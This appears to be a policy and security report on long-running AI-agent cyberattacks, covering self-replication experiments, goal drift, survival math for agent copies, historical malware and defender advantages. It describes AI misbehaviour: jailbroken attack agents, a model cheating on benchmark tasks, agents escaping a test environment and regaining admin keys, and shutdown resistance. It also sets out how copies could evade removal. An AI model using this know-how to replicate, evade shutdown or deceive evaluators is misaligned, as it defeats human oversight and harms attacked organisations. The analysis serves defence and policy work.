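Anthropic could study the 2025 campaign in detail because the group used Claude, but it cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models or with open-weight models they run themselves. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had disabled an account probably linked to the Zhuhai hacker. After that, the hacker appears only in the records of other tools. As attackers move to models they control, providers will see fewer campaigns even if the total grows.

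Most of the organisations reporting these attacks sell protection against them. Google published its November findings alongside *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), an announcement that promotes its defence product. Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words such as "first" and "unprecedented", and with estimates of how narrowly an attack failed. It is a weaker reason to doubt the specific records, especially when they show agents failing. The Cairn campaign has the best outside support, because a reporter examined its activity and several victims responded.

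Adding the numbers from these reports together would probably count some victims more than once. Google has seen attackers use Cairn against organisations in Asia and an American aerospace organisation, and Knudsen (2026), in *Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper*, reported in October that Gambit was tracking automated attacks on 100 companies. NorForge may have counted some of the same activity.

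Most of the known successes were against websites and other systems open to the internet. TrendAI compared the attackers' work to "looking for unlocked doors", with AI allowing them to try thousands. A company's product support site may have little connection to its internal systems, so breaking into it is weak evidence that agents could spend months inside a well-defended network. The main exception is Anthropic's case, which included government agencies and major technology companies. But Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot judge their defences, and people approved every important step. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that states still had an "edge" in long, sophisticated operations against particular targets.

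## What stops an agent from running, and what it takes to continue

An agent stops only when it loses something it needs to run or when somebody stops it. It doesn't get tired, change jobs or retire, as people who break into networks do. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so a copy started a year later has the same skills as the first.

| What happens | What the operator loses | What it takes to continue |
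|---|---|---|
| The budget runs out | Time | More money |
| The context window fills up | Details missing from the saved notes | A shorter record or a new copy |
| Errors pile up | Confidence in the record | A new copy and an earlier, sound version of the record |
| The provider closes the account | Every copy that used the account | Access elsewhere, or another model |
| Police or a hosting company seize the hardware | The copies, and any records stored only there | Other hardware and a backup |
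| The developer retires the model | The model | A different model that can use the same notes |

Money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. At the prices in vLLM's comparison, running one session continuously for a year would cost about $100,000 through rented access to Claude Opus 5. A DeepSeek V4 Pro session would cost less than $1,000 a year on hardware that the operator owns and keeps busy.

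An operator who rents access to a model can lose it simply because the developer withdraws it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated earlier test results for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

### Handing the work to a new copy

A successor can continue from an earlier copy's notes, as happened among OpenAI's agents in July, but it gets only what that copy wrote down. If the notes omit failed approaches, the successor may repeat them. If the notes don't record how certain each finding is, it may treat a guess as a fact.

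Small losses add up when each copy summarises the previous copy's summary. If every summary keeps 95 percent of the important details, 60 percent remain after ten handovers and 8 percent after fifty. Keeping the original findings in files prevents this.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a job failed when one agent handed it to another. The first agent broke into a machine, then passed the login details and a goal to a second agent, which had to install a copy of the model there. The second agent started with an empty context, which left more room for its part of the job. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, the first agent gained full control of the machine in 64 percent of runs, but the second agent located the model's files in only 26 percent of all runs. About six in ten successful break-ins were therefore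 followed by a failure right after the handover. The files were on the machine where the first agent was working, so a fuller briefing might have helped.

A successor that inherits good notes can also do better than a copy that starts from nothing. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well agents could get a model running on unfamiliar devices. Passing on notes about earlier technical problems raised the success rate from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

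Small models depend most on saved notes. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes how they retry failed attacks, and how a password they discovered can drop out of the context before they need it. The worm's harness compensated by saving discoveries in a separate memory and returning them to the model when they became relevant.

### How long an agent stays reliable

METR's time horizons measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the agent runs. Newsroom America reports that Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the November 2026 update, which put the best models at about a working week. Models did worse than people on one of the open-ended tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments.

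METR needed longer tasks because its earlier measurements had become very uncertain at the top of the range. In January its collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a likely range from just under 3 hours to just over 12. In June it could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. An attacker would not mind an agent that got into a network by an unexpected route, but would gain nothing from one that faked evidence of a break-in.

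Agents get further through long tasks because they can notice and repair many of their mistakes. If a single mistake ruined the task, an agent that got each step right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 1,000 steps in 37 percent of attempts and 5,000 steps in less than 1 percent.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly connected to how full the context window was, so a larger window would probably not prevent them.

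An operator can reduce the work lost to failures by checking the agent's progress at intervals. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a task that would take a person a week, and the operator needs four such tasks done in a row. Without checks, the agent needs 16 attempts at the whole sequence on average, or 64 weeks' worth of work. If the operator can check each task and repeat it when it fails, each takes two attempts on average, for a total of eight weeks' worth. These savings depend on the check being reliable and the failures doing no lasting harm.

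### Drift from the original goal

An agent can also keep working competently toward the wrong goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this by giving agents the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation, then pressuring them to pursue something else. Recent models mostly kept to the goal. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift instead of correcting it.

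Starting a new copy of an agent gets rid of a full context, but the old copy's notes can pass on any misunderstanding of the task. Replacing a cheap model with a better one halfway through may not help either, since the better model may rely on the record it receives without checking it.

Shortening the record can also cause drift. *The Horizon Gap* describes how this compression can erase information without the agent or its operator noticing. For example, if the summary omits an operator's instruction to leave hospitals alone, the agent has no reason to avoid the next hospital it finds. Giving every new copy the original instructions word for word would prevent this particular loss.

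Drift is hard to catch as it happens because each action looks reasonable on its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow even a good plan, and that a check at the end may reveal the problem only after a lot of wasted work. The paper proposes training a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works. In a campaign lasting months, the second agent would have to run just as long, and it could drift too.

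### Why the model usually runs outside the victim's network

Large open-weight models typically take up about 150 to 800 gigabytes, and the newest can be larger. Classic malware takes up a few megabytes at most. The table shows how long each file takes to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

| File | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment) | 0.5 MB | 0.04 seconds |
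| WannaCry (a worm from 2017) | 3.6 MB | 0.3 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, compressed | 3.8 GB | 5 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, compressed | 19.9 GB | 27 minutes |
| Llama 3.2-Vision-90B | 180 GB | 4 hours |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 812 GB | 18 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours |

Defenders have a good chance of noticing a transfer of several hundred gigabytes or a model that keeps a company's GPUs busy. Most machines in an ordinary office could not run a large model anyway. An attacker therefore usually runs the model elsewhere and sends its commands to a small program inside the victim's network.

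In this arrangement, the program inside the network depends on a connection to the model for instructions. If defenders cut that connection, the agent loses its foothold, but it is still running on the operator's hardware with its notes intact and can look for another way in.

A small model can run inside the network, so the agent needs no outside connection to choose its next action. Even a compressed 7-billion-parameter model is about a thousand times the size of WannaCry, but it fits on an ordinary laptop. Such models contain less security knowledge and make more mistakes than larger ones. The adaptive worm in the June 2026 study used a model that needed only one GPU. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that model.

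Zhou and Freeman divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes that cost $55 each, installing it themselves. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to 华尔街见闻. At that speed, it would take 19 minutes to produce 444 tokens, the median output for one step in vLLM's coding sessions. Kimwolf, a real botnet, had infected more than two million devices, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. The researchers calculated that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100s.

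Infecting two million devices would be a poor way to get computing power, because an operator could rent 40 H100s for $80 an hour. The advantage would be that no cloud company could switch off all the infected devices.

### Tests of self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica has to include the model's weights, the harness and the software needed to run them.

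In 2025 no model could reliably do all of this. AISI tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four areas: getting resources, obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The institute concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many components of it and were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could set up rented machines but failed completely at the identity checks that cloud providers use.

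Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence, including the break-in, in May 2026. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, produced a working copy in 6 percent of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 percent. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent.

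Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19 percent of runs and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33 percent, the same rate as GPT-5.4. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it copied itself in only 7 percent of the total.

The copies could then make more copies. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Air and colleagues ended the experiment there, although the last copy could have continued. Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit and no defences.

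The adaptive worm was tested on a more varied network of 33 machines in 15 seven-day runs. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. It also exploited three flaws published after its model's training ended, because it could read the public warnings about them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers these results stronger evidence that the worm could adapt than that it could stay hidden, since the network was deliberately vulnerable and the researchers had not tried to make the worm stealthy.

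The most recent results come from Zhou and Freeman's October study. In an isolated network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 installed an 8-billion-parameter model on all eight target devices in four of five runs, and on seven devices in the other. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, but models of up to 30 billion parameters still made mistakes when they had to complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected these models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate. They thought a group of such agents might take days to double in number.

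*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that critics objected that the tests were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere, and concluded that the experiments did not show self-replication. By the definition above they are right, because GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model rather than a copy of itself. The same objection applies to the Claude and GPT results in Air and colleagues' study, but not to the Qwen models or the adaptive worm, which copied themselves and continued from the new machines.

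These experiments show that agents can make copies on weakly protected machines. They give little idea of how long the copies would last, because nobody was trying to remove them.

### How long a group of copies survives

Suppose each running copy has a removal rate of h, the chance per day that somebody shuts it down or it loses what it needs to run. Its average life is then 1/h, or ten days if h is 0.10 per day. Suppose also that each copy starts another at a rate of r per day.

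If r is no greater than h, the group will eventually die out. If r is greater than h, it may still die out through bad luck early on. For a group that starts with n copies,

chance of extinction = (h ÷ r)ⁿ

To see why, let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. There are two possibilities for what happens to the copy next. With probability h ÷ (h + r), somebody removes it before it has started another, and the line has ended. Otherwise there are two copies, and both of their lines have to end, which has probability q². Therefore

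q = h ÷ (h + r) + [r ÷ (h + r)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and h ÷ r, and the smaller one is q, the chance that a single copy's line goes extinct. With n copies, all n lines have to end, so the chance of extinction is qⁿ.

At h = 0.10 and r = 0.12, a single copy has an 83 percent chance of eventually leaving no running descendants. A group that starts with 20 copies has about a 3 percent chance of dying out, because it can lose several copies early and still recover. The table keeps r at 0.12 and varies the removal rate h.

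| Copies at the start | h = 0.06 | h = 0.10 | h = 0.11 | h = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| 20 | Less than 0.001% | 3% | 18% | 100% |

Near the threshold, a small change has a large effect. Shortening a copy's average life from 10 days to 8.3 raises the chance of eventual extinction from 3 percent to 100 percent. But extinction can take a long time. With both rates at 0.12, a group of 20 copies has a 20 percent chance of dying out within 100 days and a 64 percent chance within a year.

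The laboratory tests allow a very rough estimate of r. In the experiment that crossed three continents, each new copy took a little under an hour. In other tests, Air and colleagues had copies launch their own successors, and about 6 percent of runs succeeded. At that success rate, a copy that made one attempt an hour would start about 1.4 new copies a day. To be sure of ending the group, defenders would have to cut the average life of a copy to about 17 hours.

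That estimate holds only while easy targets are plentiful. The researchers gave every copy a vulnerable machine to attack, but real copies would have to find their own. As a group uses up the targets within reach, r falls. The adaptive worm, for example, could not have spread beyond its 33 machines, however long it ran.

Defenders can raise h or lower r. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that dividing networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and installing security updates all still interrupt an AI worm's spread. Isolating a machine mainly raises h, while a security update lowers r by leaving copies with fewer targets.

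The formula doesn't apply to copies that an operator launches from outside, because the operator can start more even if all of them disappear.

### When one cut-off stops every copy

The 3 percent figure assumes that each copy's removal is independent of the others'. Twenty copies that share one provider account don't meet that condition.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that the provider closes the account, and the copies can't get access elsewhere. The chance that the account stays open for a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 percent. The group therefore has at least a 97 percent chance of dying out within a year, compared with a 3 percent chance of ever dying out without this risk. Starting with 20,000 copies would not help, because they would all lose access at once. Even if the daily chance is only 0.1 percent, the group has at least a 31 percent chance of dying out within a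 year, and it is certain to die out eventually.

Other things that all the copies need, such as one coordinator or one stolen password, can have the same effect. If every copy spreads through the same flaw, one update can stop the group from growing, although it won't remove the copies already running.

Some shared weaknesses are less obvious. Removing any one machine would not have stopped the adaptive worm everywhere, but its copies on weak machines relied on others with GPUs, so removing one GPU machine could have disabled several copies. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent chose to download the new copy's weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own machine. A group of agents that always did this could not grow if Hugging Face removed the weights or the victims' networks blocked the download.

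Zhou and Freeman warned that replicators on household devices would be difficult to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off. They recommended making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay," as ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports. In principle, a manufacturer could stop their spread by updating all its devices, but many cheap TV boxes rarely or never receive security updates.

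Cutting off all copies of an agent at once does not delete their saved notes if those are stored elsewhere. An operator with a backup and access to another provider could have twenty new copies continuing the same task the next day.

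## What attacks with no end date would change

Nobody has yet publicly reported a hostile AI agent that ran for years. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one of the longer known attacks on a single target, carried out by a jailbroken DeepSeek agent. The busiest Cairn campaign had lasted about three weeks by mid-October. There has been little time for longer campaigns, because the first well-documented campaign dates from September 2025. But older malware and human hacking groups have lasted for years, and their history gives some idea of what agents could add.

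### Stuxnet's expiry date

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, explain that it reprogrammed the controllers of industrial machinery and hid the changes from its operators. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) summarises their figures on the worm's spread. They traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, attacked between June 2009 and May 2010. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, about 40 percent of them outside Iran.

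Stuxnet's creators gave it an end date. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* traces this date to eight bytes in the worm's settings that encoded 24 June 2012, three years after the release of the first variant known at the time. The HACCA report repeats a claim that Stuxnet erased itself on that date. But Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) quotes O Murchu as saying that the code would still run. It only stopped copying itself to USB sticks, its main way of spreading.

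The end date therefore limited how long Stuxnet could spread but not how far, and most of the unintended spread happened well before that date. An operator can also continue an operation past an expiry date by releasing a new version. Researchers later found an older version of Stuxnet that was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, but its replacement was already circulating 11 days earlier.

### Conficker without its operators

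Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied its next six years in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. Each infected computer checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, and the operators needed to control only one of those addresses. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking all these addresses, which cut the operators off from most of the botnet. The operators used the part they could still reach to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people, and in 2011 police arrested several people linked to the scheme.

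The worm kept spreading after its operators lost most of their control, and infections peaked more than a year and a half later, around the end of 2010. In the median country, the number of infections then fell by 37 percent a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million computers still had the worm in 2014. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Internet providers may have thought that a botnet without operators was not worth cleaning up.

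Code can therefore survive for years after everyone has lost interest in it, if it costs nothing to run and nobody has a strong reason to remove it. Conficker could not do much in that state because it had no way to choose a new purpose or method. An abandoned agent could still choose new ones, but only while its inference was paid for.

### Volt Typhoon and the work of keeping access

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date its campaign from mid-2021 to the present. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued an advisory on the group. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reports signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at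 least five years, which would predate the campaign's mid-2021 start. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis, which Bamber and Shelley say is likely to be a conflict over Taiwan.

The group rarely used malware once it was inside a network. It relied on stolen accounts, did very little with them, and returned over several years to check that they still worked. At one victim, it probably copied the central password database from three different servers over four years. At another, it did so twice in nine months.

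In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a botnet of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its connections. The group now relies on short-lived chains of hijacked devices and can build a new chain in under two minutes, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Black Lotus Labs, the research team that discovered the new network, has notified hundreds of victims. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

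Stuxnet and Conficker lasted because copies of a program survived, whereas Volt Typhoon relied on skilled people to keep renewing its access. A state was willing to pay those people for years without any visible result. Agents could make such sustained work much cheaper.

### What constant attention could add

A network that is secure today may not be secure next month. Suppose a usable gap opens four times a year and the staff close each one after three days. An attacker who checks at fixed intervals will miss many of these gaps.

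| Attacker checks | Share of gaps found | Average wait for a usable gap | Chance of finding one within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 10% | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Once a week | 43% | 7 months | 89% |
| Every day | 100% | 3 months | 100% |

Conventional scanning programs can already check for known flaws every day. An agent could also work out how to exploit an unfamiliar flaw before staff fix it, much as Google's exploit_agent does with software updates. This matters most against organisations that fix flaws quickly. If staff took a month to fix each flaw, an attacker who checked monthly would find them all.

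Changes to a network also make it worth trying again, since a new supplier, server or employee may provide a way in. If each change gave an agent a 2 percent chance of success, it would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once over 50 changes, but a human team would probably have switched to another target long before then.

Agents could also maintain many footholds at once. Suppose an operator has a 20 percent chance of losing any given foothold each month. With one foothold, access lasts five months on average. If the operator has three in the same network and agents replace any that are lost by the next month, the chance of losing all three in the same month is 0.8 percent, and access lasts about ten years on average. This assumes that the losses are independent, but they often are not, because defenders who discover one foothold usually look for others.

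After a thorough clean-up, a new copy of the agent could start again from the old notes about the network, the staff and everything that had worked. Defenders can make these notes less useful by changing the network as well as removing the intruder.

Once inside a network, an agent could read far more than a human team has time for. Just Security describes how small models could run on a victim's machines, sort through the files and send out only the most valuable ones. The attacker would then not need to copy large amounts of data, which defenders are more likely to notice.

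### The decay of access and the risk of exposure

Attackers lose access over time unless they renew it, because employees leave, administrators change passwords, and companies replace old equipment. Conficker infections fell 37 percent a year, which is probably near the slow end, since most of the infected computers belonged to people who did not know or care about the worm. A bank or a power company should remove intruders faster. An agent's notes also go out of date, so an agent that returns after a year may act on a description of the network that is no longer accurate.

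Watching a target costs little. At the prices in vLLM's comparison, watching one for ten minutes a day would cost about $690 a year through rented access to Claude Opus 5, or about $7 with a DeepSeek session on hardware that the operator owns and keeps busy. Watching 1,000 targets would cost about $7,000 to $690,000 a year.

Exposure may be a larger drawback. Suppose each action inside a victim's network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting the defenders. A person who takes 20 actions a month has an 11 percent chance of exposure over five years. An agent that acts every 37 seconds, the pace of vLLM's coding sessions, has an 80 percent chance of exposure within a week. Waiting costs less for an agent than for a person, but an agent that acts at full speed gives up much of the benefit of waiting.

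An operator should keep watching a target as long as

q × V > a + e × L

where q is the chance per month that a usable gap appears, V the value of getting in, a the monthly cost of attention, e the chance per month that the watching itself exposes the operation, and L what the operator would lose if that happened. Take a target worth $50,000 with a 1 percent chance of a gap each month. Waiting is then worth $500 a month, and rented attention costs $58 of that. If exposure would cost the operator $1 million in other footholds and secret methods, the watching is worthwhile only if e is below 0.044 percent. Making attention free would raise that limit only to 0.05 percent.

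Current agents may be poorly suited to this kind of work. Volt Typhoon's success depended on doing almost nothing for long periods, whereas OpenAI's agents in July had learned in training to keep trying when a task seemed blocked. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that the agents in the criminal campaigns it tracked left distinctive traces, even though they used standard tools. An operator could tell an agent to stay quiet, but the agent would still have to judge correctly, perhaps for years, which actions are worth the risk. Defenders can also use agents to watch their networks continuously, which would raise e.

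### How an operator could lose control

The HACCA report discusses what would happen if an operator could no longer direct or stop an agent. The agent might pursue its goal in a way the operator never intended, causing an attack on a military network to spread to hospitals. A rival might seize the channel that carries the agent's orders. Several agents might interact in ways that nobody predicted.

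Losing control would not by itself create a lasting threat, because an agent without an operator may soon run out of money. IAPS argues that a rogue HACCA would have to meet several further conditions. It would have to:

- earn or steal enough money or computing power to cover its costs;
- keep pursuing a harmful goal without drifting away from it;
- have no working kill switch, or disable it, and resist its operator's other attempts to regain control;
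- run in enough places to survive when police or hosting companies shut some copies down;
- remain capable enough to cope with new defences and newer agents.

IAPS considers this unlikely for the first HACCAs and expects that many would stop operating before doing much damage. Even a group of agents that earned enough to cover its costs might become what the report calls "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that the authorities keep in check. The report doubts that agents would get even that far if spare computing power were scarce or other agents took it first. Drift could also make an agent less harmful over time.

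Two developments could make the threat more serious. If models learned continuously from experience, a rogue agent might improve without the resources of a major AI company. A weak or hostile government might also protect a rogue agent in return for money or intelligence. IAPS calls the second highly speculative, since the agent would need exceptional diplomatic skill and officials would have good reason to distrust it. IAPS still recommends preparing for loss of control, because agents may become hard to shut down with little warning once they can pay for themselves.

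### How much of this the evidence supports

Partial evidence suggests that agents can obtain their own computing power. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to carry out a whole attack without human help, using other people's models. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same agent recruited others to mine cryptocurrency. Together, these would give an agent free inference and an income. But the owner of a hijacked model can cut off the agent's access, and no publicly known agent has paid for itself over months. GPT-5's simulated search of smart contracts barely covered its costs.

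The evidence on whether agents can keep to a goal is mixed. Recent models resist direct pressure fairly well, but they can drift from the goal when they continue from the record of an earlier agent that drifted, and they sometimes break down on long tasks. A rogue agent would have to avoid such failures for months or years, with nobody to restart it from a sound record.

The July incident is the closest real case of an operator losing control. The HACCA report includes a fictional scenario set in 2029 in which an agent with access to its own weights breaks out of a test environment and survives elsewhere. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, but they were still running on OpenAI's hardware, so the company could stop them once it noticed. Researchers have seen models resist shutdown in lab experiments, but resisting shutdown in a lab is much easier than surviving on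 other people's machines.

The replication tests had no defenders, and Conficker is only a limited guide to how long an agent's copies would last. Conficker's victims could ignore it because it used hardly any of their computers' power, but a large model needs expensive GPUs, whose owners would notice the lost computing power. Small models on neglected household devices would be more like Conficker.

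A rogue agent would also fall behind newer models. If the length of the tasks that leading models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models released two years after the agent could handle tasks about a hundred times as long, and defenders would have access to them. The agent could replace its own model with a newer open-weight one, but it would have to preserve its goal when it switched.

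Several of the conditions now look more plausible individually than they did when IAPS wrote its report in March 2026, but no known agent has met them all together. Progress on one condition may bring progress on others, because a more capable model would probably be better at earning money, copying itself and avoiding removal.

An operator could die, go to prison or lose interest while an agent still had money to spend. The agent would just be carrying out its last instructions, so this scenario needs far fewer assumptions than one in which an agent escapes. If nobody cut it off, a single Opus 5 session could run for about five weeks on $10,000, and a DeepSeek session on busy hardware could run for about ten years.

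### Expiry dates and shutdown as operators' duties

Operators can stop an agent with a kill switch, but only if they notice the problem, can reach every copy and are willing to give the order. Other people may also target the switch and find it. In 2017, an outside researcher stopped the WannaCry worm by triggering a kill switch in its code. IAPS therefore wants shutdown mechanisms that operators can rely on and rivals cannot use to disable or take over the agent.

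An expiry date stops an agent without anyone having to send it an order. An operator could authorise an agent for 30 days at a time and require a person to renew the authorisation. If the operator disappeared or lost contact, the agent would stop within a month. But a broken connection could also end an operation the operator wanted to continue, which gives intelligence agencies a reason to set long periods. Stuxnet's expiry period of three years was too long to prevent most of its unintended spread.

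The limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. An instruction in the agent's record is not enough, because a summary may leave it out or the agent may ignore it. A spending limit at the provider or a timer on the operator's own server is more reliable. Neither would stop a copy of the agent running on a model installed elsewhere, so operators who want to be able to end an operation should not give an agent the model's weights or permission to copy itself.

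Stopping the agent is only part of ending an operation, because footholds, stolen passwords and notes may remain, and someone else can use them. OpenAI's later agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier ones had left behind. Conficker's victims also seem to have remained exposed to other criminals. By one count, 15 percent of the internet addresses in a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's records, although a stricter count gave 6 percent. A responsible operator would have to remove what the agent installed and delete what it stole, or tell the victim.

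Criminals are unlikely to accept any of these duties, so the duties matter mainly for states and for companies that test security. Just Security recommends that senior officials approve high-risk operations based on a written risk assessment. That approval could easily include an end date. Just Security also warns against relying on technical safeguards alone, because HACCAs are built to get around safeguards and other states may try to sabotage them.

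### Operations that outlive a dispute

Governments usually prepare cyber operations for a particular conflict. If the conflict ends, human operators can receive new orders, but an agent that has lost contact with its operator, or that everyone has forgotten, may keep following its old ones.

Suppose two states settle a dispute, and then an agent that one of them launched a year earlier shuts down a port in the other. The victim would have to decide whether the other government had broken the agreement, had lost control of its agent or was being impersonated. The government that launched the agent might not know either. Even if it did, it could prove its innocence only by revealing a secret operation.

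A foothold that is never used could cause a similar crisis if the victim discovers it at a bad moment. An American power company that found access Volt Typhoon had gained in case of a conflict over Taiwan could not tell from the access itself whether Beijing still planned to use it.

IAPS notes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, which gives some reason for calm. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, caused billions of dollars of damage around the world, but no state treated it as a reason for war. States have strong reasons to avoid war and can usually take time to find out what happened. Direct communication also helps, although Russia said in 2024 that its crisis hotline with the United States was not in use.

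The danger is greatest when a state that finds an agent in its networks has no time to ask the suspected operator about it. Some military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and a state that finds an intruder there during a crisis may think a first strike is coming. A land-based missile from Russia would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States. If the intruder were an agent left over from an earlier dispute, its operator might need longer than that to work out that the agent was its own. IAPS wants states to promise not to use HACCAs against nuclear command systems, but an agent that its operator has stopped monitoring can break that promise without anyone deciding to. To prevent this, a state would need a current record of every agent it has launched, what each may attack and when its authority ends.

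## Defenders with many agents and unlimited time

Defenders can also run many copies of an agent and keep them running for as long as they pay. A company can have some copies read its code for flaws, others write patches, and others watch its network or investigate alarms. Large companies already employ people to watch their networks around the clock. Most small organisations can't afford to, so they may gain the most from agents that work through the night.

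### What defenders can do that intruders can't

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, then asked how AI might change each one. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer. Several of the defenders' advantages matter more when both sides use agents.

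Defenders can buy as much computing power as they can afford and connect it directly to their own systems. An intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data out of the network, and either may raise an alarm. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws but an intruder can't scan on the spot or send elsewhere without risking detection. This advantage doesn't apply to open-source software, which attackers can study on their own machines. A defender's work is also legal, so a provider has no reason to close the account.

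Defenders can record almost everything that happens on their networks, whereas an intruder has to work out how the network is built. Defenders' agents can also work at full speed because they don't need to hide. An intruder's agents would probably soon reveal themselves at that pace.

### The DARPA contest

Parallel agents are well suited to searching code for flaws because each can read a different part. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic analysis of the contest, describes it as the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

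In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent of the total, or 80 percent of those found). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

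The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of each successful result, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch or an assessment of a bug report. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. The cost per flaw was high largely because seven teams were searching the same code.

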